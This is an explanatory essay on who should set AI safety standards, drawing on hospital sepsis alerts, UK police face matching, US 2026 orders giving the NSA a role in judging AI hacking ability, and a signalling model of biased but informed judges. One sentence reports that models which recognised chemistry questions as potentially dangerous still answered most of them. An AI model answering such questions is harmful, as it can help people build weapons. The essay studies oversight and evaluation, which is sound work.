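# Should the Users of an AI System Also Set Its Safety Standards?

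## What does it mean for users to set safety standards?

A safety standard for an AI system is a written measure, with a threshold, that somebody uses to judge whether the system is acceptable or dangerous. Governments write some of these standards, and AI companies write many of their own. The organisation that uses the system could also write them. A hospital that has used a diagnostic tool for two years has probably seen it fail in ways its maker never saw, which is a good reason to ask the hospital what the standard should be. But the hospital has also paid for the tool and trained its staff on it, so it has reasons to hope the tool passes. The United States has the same tension on a larger scale in 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks, both uses advanced AI models and decides which ones count as having dangerous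 hacking ability.

The developer is the company or laboratory that builds the system. A user body is an organisation that uses the system and depends on it, such as a hospital, a bank or a spy agency. Affected people are those who do not control the system but may be harmed by its use.

Product certification uses a similar vocabulary. The US standards institute NIST defines the first party as the supplier, the second party as the purchaser or user, and a third party as one with no interest in dealings between the two. StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches* adds that a third party must be independent of the customer as well as the supplier. So a customer who tests a product counts as an interested party. Neither scheme has a category for people who don't sell or buy the product but may still be hurt by it.

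Some hospitals use an AI system to warn of sepsis, a runaway response to infection in which organs start to fail and early antibiotics save lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, builds the best-known one. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and when the score crosses a threshold, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version was in 731 hospitals as of August 2025. Here Epic is the developer, the hospital is the user body, and the patients are the affected people. Hospitals commonly get predictive AI from the company that sells them their records system. In the national survey reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah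 and colleagues, 2025), 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI inside their records system in 2024, and 80% of those got at least some of it from that system's vendor.

### Four jobs

A hospital that "sets the standard" for its sepsis alert could be doing any of four jobs: writing the measure and the threshold, running the tests, deciding whether the system meets the standard (the determination), or reviewing that decision once the system is in use.

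How a standard defines its measure can determine whether a model passes. Most sepsis studies report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly picked patient who develops sepsis above a randomly picked patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, computed the AUC in two ways for the same Epic model on the same 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. Using one peak score per patient, they got 0.86. Using every score, and checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they got 0.62. When they also muted repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, the figure fell to 0.53. The peak-score method makes the model look better because it uses hindsight. For a patient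 who developed sepsis, it counts only the hours just before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. This model would pass or fail a standard requiring an AUC of 0.8 depending on the method used, a choice that few readers of the standard would notice.

The definition of the disease also affects how well a model appears to perform. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three established definitions to 198,494 visits at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They found sepsis in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of visits, and the model's AUC was 0.89, 0.85 or 0.94 respectively. The definition with the highest AUC is also the one used for official reporting of hospital quality in the United States, but a larger share of alerts were correct under the 2.9% definition. A hospital free to choose both the definition and the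 statistic could pick a combination that made its model look better.

Each health system also picks its own alert threshold, though Epic suggested 25 as a starting point. Tuttle and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 25, the model flagged 62% of the 1,049 stays with sepsis (about 650) and 12.4% of the 30,902 stays without it (about 3,830), or roughly six false alerts for every true one. Lowering the threshold catches more sepsis but causes more false alarms, so every setting involves a trade-off.

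There is a good argument for leaving this choice to hospitals. Wong and colleagues studied four US health systems and found the threshold each would need to catch 60% of its cases. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. Each site had tuned the model to its own patients, which may account for part of the gap, but a single national threshold would have caught different shares of cases at the two sites.

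Developers' tests of their own models sometimes give better results than outside tests, but not always. Epic's own studies of its first sepsis model reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled outside studies of the same model and found 0.65. For the second version, Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86, and Wong and colleagues found a similar 0.82 to 0.92 using one peak-style result per stay.

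Running tests also differs from designing them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes an international test of AI agents in 2025 for which Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record shows no Kenyan staff running a model. Adan and colleagues also found the reverse, where a body runs tests that others designed. Similarly, a hospital that runs its vendor's validation procedure on its own patients takes part in the testing, but the vendor has decided what counts as success.

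Tests alone cannot settle the determination, because whether six false alerts per true one is tolerable depends on how one weighs nurses' time against missed infections. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes it a design principle that outside AI evaluators provide findings as evidence, and that regulators, courts, insurers or buyers then decide what follows from them. Hospitals usually make this decision themselves. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 66% of hospitals named a special committee or task force as accountable for evaluating predictive AI and 60% named department heads, with most naming several bodies.

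Review after launch matters because patients, staff habits and software versions change. In the same survey, 79% of hospitals using predictive AI said they evaluated it after deployment, though only 58% did so for all or most of their models.

British policing shows how widely the four jobs can be divided. Forces search a national database of about 19 million custody photographs with a face-matching algorithm. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an evaluation of that algorithm, the ministry bought the software, the National Physical Laboratory tested it, and the ministry then asked a police inspectorate to look into its use. The police chiefs' council, which represented the users, had one job, setting the match threshold, but it proved to be a powerful one. Outside review had not worked, which suggests that a reviewer who relies on users to report problems may learn of them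 late. The laboratory's tests had found bias, and police chiefs had known about it since September 2024. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy head of the UK data regulator said her office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the ministry and the police.

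### Three positions a user can be in

How much a user's stake in an AI system biases their judgement depends on who is harmed when the system fails and what the user would lose by refusing it.

Pilots fly in the aircraft that the autopilot steers, so if they accept a lax standard for autopilots, they can die along with their passengers. Most of the savings from approving a cheap autopilot early go to the airline. Users in this position therefore have good reason to be strict, and their interests mostly match those of the other people on board. However, a pilot who wants a strict standard may still not know what is wrong with the software.

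The police are in a different position, because their use of the system puts other people at risk. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, tests had found that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for images of women and Black people. The police chiefs' council raised the confidence threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. At the Home Office's figure of about 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from about 14,000 searches with a possible match to about 3,500. Forces complained, and the council reversed the change the following month.

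The forces did lose leads, although the figures do not show how many of those leads were any good. The Home Office points out that trained staff check every match and that police treat results as intelligence, never as evidence. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. Still, officers had much more access to the decision than the people in the database did. Officers dealt with the drawbacks of the higher threshold every day and could tell the people who had set it. The harm from the lower threshold fell on people in the database, who could not object because the Home Office did not publish the findings until December 2025. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026), the government promised an independent watchdog for police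 technology and mandatory independent testing for bias.

A user can also need a system so much that it is hard to refuse. Wong and colleagues would ideally have run Epic's old and new sepsis models side by side without sending alerts to the wards, but they could not because the hospitals depended on the models for patient care. Dependence can also block outside scrutiny. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside developer to pull data from its own algorithmic system, and failed to give the state auditor complete and timely records.

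Users who need a tool in this way have reason both to report its faults and to keep using it. A hospital that relies on its sepsis alert wants to hear about faults, since it will have to live with them, and it may be very frank with the vendor's engineers. But it dreads finding that it should switch the alert off. Such a user would probably be a good source of evidence but a lenient judge. In a public body, this leniency is a form of mission bias, the tendency to judge a tool leniently, or to claim control of it, because the body's own mission needs the tool. This bias doesn't require financial gain. The police officers who wanted their leads back, for example, presumably wanted to catch criminals.

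The positions overlap. A missed case of sepsis harms the patient and not the committee that chose the alert threshold, so the hospital's position is close to that of the police. But the hospital bears some of the harm too, because deaths on its wards lead to lawsuits and damage its reputation. Its staff also have to deal with every false alarm, while a missed case may never be traced back to the threshold. If this difference affects the thresholds hospitals choose, it probably leads them to choose ones that produce fewer alerts.

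### Independence and domain expertise

A judge is independent if they have no stake in the result. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which writes the rules for auditing public bodies, lists seven threats to independence, covering four kinds of stake that matter here. An auditor has a financial stake if they own shares in the organisation under audit or depend on its fees. They have a career stake if outsiders can influence their pay, promotion or continued employment. A stake in the mission falls under what GAO calls the bias threat, which includes loyalty to a group, an organisation or a level of government, and firm preconceptions about a programme's aims. The chain of command creates a structural threat whenever auditors sit within the reporting line of the people they audit. For example, a hospital's AI committee may report to the executive who signed the contract with Epic,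 even if it owns no Epic shares.

Current proposals for AI evaluators focus on their ties to developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit. The rest of the team need only disclose theirs, because many AI experts own such shares. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) rejects a blanket ban on people with past links to developers as impractical, and asks instead that evaluators have full editorial control, disclose conflicts and receive no payment that depends on the outcome. A police force or a spy agency could meet all these conditions and still badly want the system approved. Kalkar and colleagues warn that ideological commitments can also determine which evidence evaluators pursue, even when nobody intends it.

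GAO also lists the threat of self-review, where people judge their own earlier work. Dutta and colleagues came close to this, since staff at Mass General Brigham trained the sepsis model on their own patients and then tested it. They still reported high rates of false alarms, so self-review is a risk but does not prove that a result is bad. NASA gives a reason to bring in outsiders even when everyone is honest. Its independent software reviewers found problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both.

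Domain expertise is knowledge of how a system behaves in real work, gained by doing that work. Epic's sepsis model needs a blood count to give reliable scores in a patient's first hour, and hospitals differ in how fast they can draw and process one, so Wong and colleagues had to leave out 9.8% of sepsis cases at one site and 30.1% at another. A nurse or a laboratory manager would know about the delay, but Epic would not know each hospital's delay from looking at its software.

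But using a system does not guarantee this knowledge. Kalkar and colleagues note that the organisations that deploy AI have access to information about what happens in real use, but that often nobody collects it. Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to check their models' accuracy on their own patients. The people affected also have some of this knowledge but are seldom asked. The study by Tuttle and colleagues, like much work of its kind, involved no patients.

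The question is which of the four jobs a dependent user should hold, and under what checks. A dependent user is one whose errors fall mainly on other people, or who cannot easily do without the system. Kalkar and colleagues would keep the people who set rules from applying them, and keep those who apply them from policing themselves. This would stop a hospital from holding all four jobs at once, but it does not settle which of them, if any, the hospital should hold. Setting the threshold is the hardest job to assign. Local knowledge matters most there, as the gap between 14 in Michigan and 37 in Atlanta suggests, but British police forces got their threshold changed in their own favour within a month.

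## How does the United States test AI models that its own security agencies use?

Two documents that President Trump signed three days apart in June 2026 largely set out how the United States tests these models. The first creates a test for AI models that are unusually good at hacking. In the second, Trump told the armed forces and the spy agencies to adopt the best models quickly, and asked some of those agencies to write the methods for testing them. The NSA has a leading part in both.

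### The order on hacking ability

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the text of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models with standardised tests. The Defense Department acts through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the head of CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks. The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", roughly a model's skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. A model that exceeds a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model".

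The Commerce Department has a smaller role. The government's civilian AI testers work there, in a centre called CAISI inside NIST, but the order only requires the three departments to consult Commerce, along with the White House chief of staff and the president's science adviser.

The next sentence is the most important: "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Before deciding, the director must consult the National Cyber Director (who advises the president on cybersecurity), the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. Commerce is not on this second list.

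The phrase "such a determination" is ambiguous. The previous sentence is about determining the threshold, so the plain grammatical reading is that the director sets it. But someone also has to decide which models meet the threshold, and the order names no other official for that job. It says only that developers can engage "the Federal Government" to find out whether a model qualifies. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, from late August, takes the order to mean that the director decides on individual models, which would make the order easier to carry out. If both readings are right, one official sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, two of the jobs that a hospital committee has when it tunes and approves its own sepsis alert.

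Designation has modest formal consequences. The order asks for a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release could come later, so the government could have access more than a month before the general public. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

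The order says that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The legal journal Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute authorising it. So a model over the threshold isn't banned. Section 2 even tells Homeland Security to make it easier, where appropriate, for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get covered models to defend themselves.

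All of this concerns hacking. A model could fall well below the threshold and still invent facts in an intelligence summary or explain how to make a nerve agent, while a model that is superb at hacking could be very dependable otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning models to human values, towards AI security, meaning protection against threats such as cyberattacks. The NSA director's decision is therefore too narrow to be called a safety determination, because it settles only one question about danger, though one the NSA knows a great deal about.

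### The memorandum on adoption

The broader question of whether a model is good enough to rely on comes up in the second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Dated 5 June, it covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others that do national security work. Under Section 2(a), they must make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Under Section 4(a), they had 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that security staff no longer have worse models than the public.

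Section 2(c) of the memorandum calls for rigorous testing and requires that the systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Section 6 defines each term. For example, it defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

Under Section 5(f), the defence secretary (acting through the NSA director) and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies, must produce standard methods for "Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation". In engineering, verification usually asks whether a system meets its specification, and validation asks whether it does what its users need. A translation model might meet its specification and still be useless for intercepted phone calls full of slang, a problem that an NSA linguist would notice but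 a general-purpose tester might not.

The people under orders to adopt the models quickly also write the tests. The memorandum provides one check, a review of the testing methods by the science adviser and the National Cyber Director before publication. Neither works for the NSA, and they might catch a sloppy test. But they report to the president who ordered rapid adoption, as do the people who write the tests, and GAO would recognise that as a structural threat to independence. The memorandum's first section also blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption. Trump did not address the memorandum to Commerce. The text also doesn't mention the Pentagon test office, which evaluates weapons independently of the services that want them, although the defence secretary could presumably bring it in.

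The test methods were due on 3 October, as was a joint strategy for managing AI risk that section 5(e) requires from the same three officials. The memorandum calls for publishing the methods only "where appropriate" and allows classified versions. The agencies could therefore finish and use the methods without ever showing them to anyone outside, so a lack of publication would not mean that they had missed the deadline.

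### The NSA as a customer

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland on 27 August, "We want access to all the models". He said the agency had used AI for decades but the new models could do far more. He didn't say which of them the agency used or whether any developer had handed over an unreleased one. As Defense One points out, "access" can mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving a model for security testing.

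Defense One relays a *New York Times* report that the NSA was already experimentally using versions of Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back from the public because of its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Current and former officials said the agency was testing the defences of US military networks with it and evaluating how well it finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

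The NSA has a great deal of domain expertise as a user. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls the government had imposed. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the White House applied the controls to Mythos 5 and to Fable, another Anthropic model, before it had implemented the June order. The administration later lifted the restrictions that had cut off the NSA.

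Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 tells agencies to ensure that no commercial entity can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which US forces depend. It also forbids companies to materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. These rules have an obvious military purpose, but they also mean that a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in its own model could not switch the model off or patch it while the government decided what to do.

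The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over a similar issue. Anthropic had limited certain military uses of its models and declined when the Pentagon asked it to relax some of those limits. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The dispute was still unresolved in late August, when Defense One also reported that the NSA had obtained carve-outs with the company and was using Mythos.

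Here the user, the Pentagon, rejected safety terms that the developer, Anthropic, had set. The Pentagon's position is defensible because an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, and a software company doesn't. Anthropic's position is also defensible because it knows things about its model's failures that a general may not. Neither of them is independent. The dispute is mainly useful for showing how a powerful user body may respond to a standard it dislikes. The Pentagon could have stopped at switching suppliers, but it also gave Anthropic a label meant for security threats.

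### The fight with the Commerce Department

This job could have gone to CAISI instead of the NSA, since CAISI had a head start. The Biden administration set it up in 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI's official tasks, according to the Commerce Department, include developing evaluation methods with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Under that plan, the intelligence agencies would have supplied expertise to a civilian tester.

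In early May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements under which Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the government test their models. Within days, the page announcing the agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. According to Uren's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026), the *Washington Post* attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. The *Post*'s sources called the conflict between Commerce and national security aides a "knife fight". The National Cyber Director had meanwhile proposed a new evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence.

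A few weeks later the June order gave the NSA director the determination. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. The order's text does not require this pause. On 30 June the Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026) released a letter in which Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible. He sent a copy to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd.

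The centre also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By late October the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

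The fullest later account is an Associated Press story from 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The centre still had no permanent leader and still wasn't publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings could now be softened to suit the AI industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

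This weakens the case for the simplest alternative to the NSA, which is moving the determination back to Commerce. Commerce's civilian standards body has no spies or soldiers to equip, so in principle it can judge a hacking tool more independently. But it had an acting head, a small budget and an informal line to the White House, and officials could tell it to stop publishing. The move would take the NSA's stake in the models out of the decision, but it would not reduce pressure from senior officials.

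The intelligence agencies gained influence again in the autumn. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that on 4 October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a new AI task force whose members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Clayton now leads the task force and oversees agencies that want the models, while his office and the Pentagon jointly write the test methods under NSPM-11. The task force did not include CISA, which represents civilian networks. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, quotes experts who thought that CISA's absence could hamper work with the operators of power grids and other infrastructure, who stand to suffer if a hacking model gets loose.

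### A framework that companies had to memorise

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline and went over it with invited companies on 4 August, but didn't publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the June order makes the benchmarking classified but neither requires nor forbids publication of the framework. Companies had seen a draft and sent back edits, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version at the August meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from September, says the companies were essentially working from memory.

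The public therefore knows about the framework only through leaks. People who attended briefings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. (A closed-source model stays on its developer's servers, unlike an open model, which anyone can download and modify.) The framework reportedly doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". In September, one industry source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies, more or less, that they would know such a model when they were building one.

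If the leaks are accurate, this is a different kind of standard from the one in the June order. The order describes a fixed threshold of hacking ability, which would cover every model that can do a certain amount of damage, including next year's cheap ones. "State-of-the-art" changes whenever the best model improves, so a model covered in August might fall outside the definition by Christmas without having become any less dangerous. Excluding open models widens the gap between which models are covered and which are dangerous, because an open model with the same skills is harder to control once it's released. The classified benchmark may well be more exact than the leaked wording, but nobody outside the process can tell.

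According to leaks reported by Axios, various officials would review the models, with no single office in charge. That could dilute the NSA director's power, or it could just mean that several agencies look at a model before the director decides.

How voluntary the scheme is depends on events outside it. In June the administration had used export controls against Anthropic and had pressed OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of approved partners. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the order had in effect set up a licensing system, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar view. These critics are right about the pressure, because a company that has watched the government restrict a competitor's product will think hard before declining a voluntary review.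 However, the controls on Anthropic didn't come from an NSA determination, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly in July. The NSA director's label may matter more than the order's text suggests, but nobody has shown that it decides whether a model can go on sale.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, starting with which models it covers. In early December, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on the agency's work with developers. NSPM-11 had ordered partnerships like these, partly to protect American models from theft. The agency wouldn't say whether it had asked AI companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography, as an earlier report had claimed. If it did ask, it may have had sound security reasons, but it would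 also have been steering research into the codes it works to break.

### Does the test have to be secret?

The best argument for having the NSA test models is that it knows how hacking works. Its staff break into foreign networks and defend American ones, so they can tell a model that solves textbook exercises from one that could break into a real ministry's network. The tester's skill also affects the results. Uren describes how the software maker Mozilla fixed some 270 flaws in its Firefox browser with the help of Mythos Preview and other models. Mozilla gave much of the credit to its harnesses, the software that steers a model and filters out its false leads. A tester with a poor harness will give a dangerous model a low score, a mistake that a small civilian lab could easily make and that the NSA probably makes less often.

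There's also a good argument for secrecy. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that attackers could use a detailed hacking benchmark to evaluate and improve their own systems. Developers may also train their models on a published test, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores much less meaningful.

But these arguments apply far more strongly to the test questions than to everything else. CAISI's work on chemistry shows a middle course. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark developed with the centre that covers chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains that Scale holds back the test data so that models can't learn it. The public still knows that the test has 600 questions written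 by experts, and that Scale ran it on roughly 30 models, the best of which got about 67% right. The most worrying published result is that models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases.

The government could say as much about its hacking test without helping attackers. Publishing the threshold would be riskier, since a developer could avoid review by aiming just below it. A list of designated models would show attackers which ones are worth stealing, though they could guess most of that from developers' announcements. The case for hiding the rules on who gets early access, and on what the government may do with a model during its 30 days, is weak because those rules contain no hacking techniques.

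Secrecy matters because even experts make mistakes, and outsiders often find them. Tuttle and colleagues could show how much the sepsis model's score depended on the method because they had the data. Nobody without a security clearance can do that for the NSA's benchmark. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and outside assessors with clearances could check the test without publishing it. But the agencies decide what to share, and the order gives developers no way to appeal a result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting such results on "institutional faith". In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, pressed the administration for mandatory safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press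 Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

Secrecy also doesn't help the NSA test models on subjects it doesn't know. Uren gives the example of chemical and biological weapons, which AI companies themselves worry about and on which the agency has no special expertise. He thinks the intelligence agencies should take part in assessing models but not control the process, and for hacking alone that seems a reasonable division of labour.

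### Which way would the NSA lean?

Under the June order, the NSA's conflict of interest gives it more reason to be too strict than too lenient, the reverse of the usual worry. Designating a model opens the way to early access, and the agency wants access to everything. A needless designation mostly burdens the developer. It may delay a release and hand a valuable secret to the government, whose computers would then be a richer target for thieves, as the Congressional Research Service warns. The agency also has its own reason to avoid missing a dangerous model, since it has to defend government networks against whatever the model can do.

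The NSA could also use its early access to a model for spying. The agency exploits security flaws as well as fixing them, and a flaw that a new model finds is most useful to a spy before anyone has patched it. The order says that "use" requirements will apply to the government's access, but those are in the unpublished framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA may only test a model during the 30 days or may also use it against foreign networks.

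The agency also has reasons to limit how many models it designates. Developers can leave a voluntary scheme if the agency asks for too much, and testing takes time and skilled people. The leaked definition looks narrow, and sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. The director may not have written that definition, though, so it may not show how broadly the agency would choose to designate models.

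Eagerness to deploy, on the other hand, gives the NSA little direct reason to rate a model below the hacking threshold, because it can use a covered model as freely as any other. It may have an indirect reason. The agency lost Mythos 5 once to export controls, so it may hesitate to officially label a tool it needs as dangerous, in case someone else in the government reacts to the label. This is speculation, but users who depend on a tool do make this kind of calculation.

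Leniency is a much bigger worry under NSPM-11. Its tests measure whether a model is reliable and controllable enough for security work, and a demanding test would delay tools that the president wants in use immediately. The NSA has good reason to test hard for errors that would hurt the agency itself, such as a botched break-in that can expose the whole operation. Other errors would harm people who never hear about them, such as someone whose messages a model wrongly marks as suspicious. Kosiba says that a human will always "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complies with the law. The Home Office gives a similar assurance about face matches, although police chiefs had gone back to the threshold that gave more biased results.

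So an agency could be too strict under the June order and too lenient under NSPM-11, and the evidence needed to check for either is missing. For the June order, a dated list of the models that the government tested and designated would be a start. If it designated nearly every model it tested as covered, including some that independent researchers found to be mediocre at hacking, that would suggest it was using the designation to gain access to models. Checking NSPM-11 would require data on how often models failed the agencies' own tests and whether the agencies then stopped using them.

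## When is an informed but interested judge better than a neutral one?

An agency that leans towards approving its own tools may still judge them better than a neutral body that has never used them. Whether it does depends on how far the agency leans and how little the neutral body knows. In economists' standard model of this trade-off, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), an informed person with a stake in the result advises someone else, who then decides. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) examines when the decision-maker would do better to let the informed person decide.

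### A model with one number for bias

Suppose the permissiveness of a safety standard ranges from 0 (nobody may use the system) to 1 (anyone may use it for anything). The right level is the best one when the interests of other affected people are counted along with the user's. Only the user knows what that level is. Everyone else considers all levels equally likely to be right.

The user wants a standard that is more permissive than the right one by a fixed amount, b. If the right standard is 0.4 and b is 0.1, the user wants 0.5. The loss from a wrong standard is the square of the error, so an error of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01 and an error of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.09, which is nine times as large.

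A neutral judge who knows nothing does best by choosing 0.5. The error can then be up to 0.5 in either direction, and the average squared error is 1/12. A user with full authority always sets the standard too high by b, for a squared error of b². The user is therefore the better judge when b² is less than 1/12, or b is below about 0.29.

That is a surprisingly large bias to tolerate, more than a quarter of the scale. The user does better because their error is always the same size, while the uninformed judge is sometimes wrong by almost half the scale, and squaring the errors gives those large ones much more weight.

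The wider the range of possible answers, the more biased an informed judge can be and still do better than a neutral one. In the sepsis study by Wong and colleagues, health systems needed alert thresholds between 14 and 37 to catch the same share of cases. If a national regulator knew only that a hospital's right threshold lay in that range, the regulator's best single choice would be about 25. A hospital would do better by choosing for itself as long as its preferred threshold was within about 6.6 points of the right one (0.29 times the 23-point range). This estimate is rough at best, because the range comes from four health systems and the calculation assumes that every threshold in it is equally likely.

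### Why not just ask the user?

The compromise of having the neutral judge ask the user and then decide works badly when the judge can't check the answer. If the judge believed every report, a user who knew that the right level was 0.4 but wanted 0.5 would report 0.5. If the judge then subtracted 0.1 from every report, the user would report 0.6.

Crawford and Sobel proved that the two sides can only settle on vague reports, in which the user reveals only the interval that contains the right level. (*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects the proof, but the theorem stands.) At b = 0.1, the most informative report is either "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the judge responds by choosing 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoint of the reported interval.

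The user has no reason to lie about which of the two intervals contains the right level. If the right level is 0.3, the user wants 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65. If it's lower, the user prefers 0.15, and if it's higher, 0.65. With three or more intervals, the user would sometimes gain by naming the wrong one, so the judge would stop believing the reports.

The average squared error within an interval is its width squared divided by 12, and the chance of landing in the interval equals its width. The judge who listens therefore loses (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. This is much less than the 0.083 that a judge who knows nothing loses, but about three times the 0.01 that a user with full authority loses.

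The user is the better judge whenever b is small enough for the user's report to be informative. With two intervals, a neutral judge who listens to the report loses b² + 1/48, compared with b² if the user decides, and the user still does better with more intervals. Once b reaches 0.25, the user can't credibly report anything, so asking makes no difference. Dessein similarly found, in a more general model, that a decision-maker should hand over the decision rather than just ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

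All this applies to decisions on a sliding scale, such as where to put a threshold, but a determination is a yes-or-no decision. For yes-or-no decisions, *Accept or Reject* finds that listening to the expert and handing over the decision have the same outcome if the judge has no other information. The judge can only follow the recommendation or ignore it, and a judge who always follows it has in effect handed over the decision. So moving the determination on hacking models from the NSA to the Commerce Department might change very little if Commerce relied on the NSA for its evidence instead of running its own tests.

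### Adding a limit or a test

If an outside body, such as a legislature, sets a ceiling on permissiveness and lets the user choose any level up to it, the best ceiling is 1 − b. For example, when b = 0.3, the ceiling is 0.7. When the right level is below 0.4, the user gets what they want and the loss is b², as before. When the right level is above 0.4, the user hits the ceiling and settles for 0.7. But 0.7 is the midpoint between 0.4 and 1, so it's also the best choice for anyone who knows only that the right level is above 0.4.

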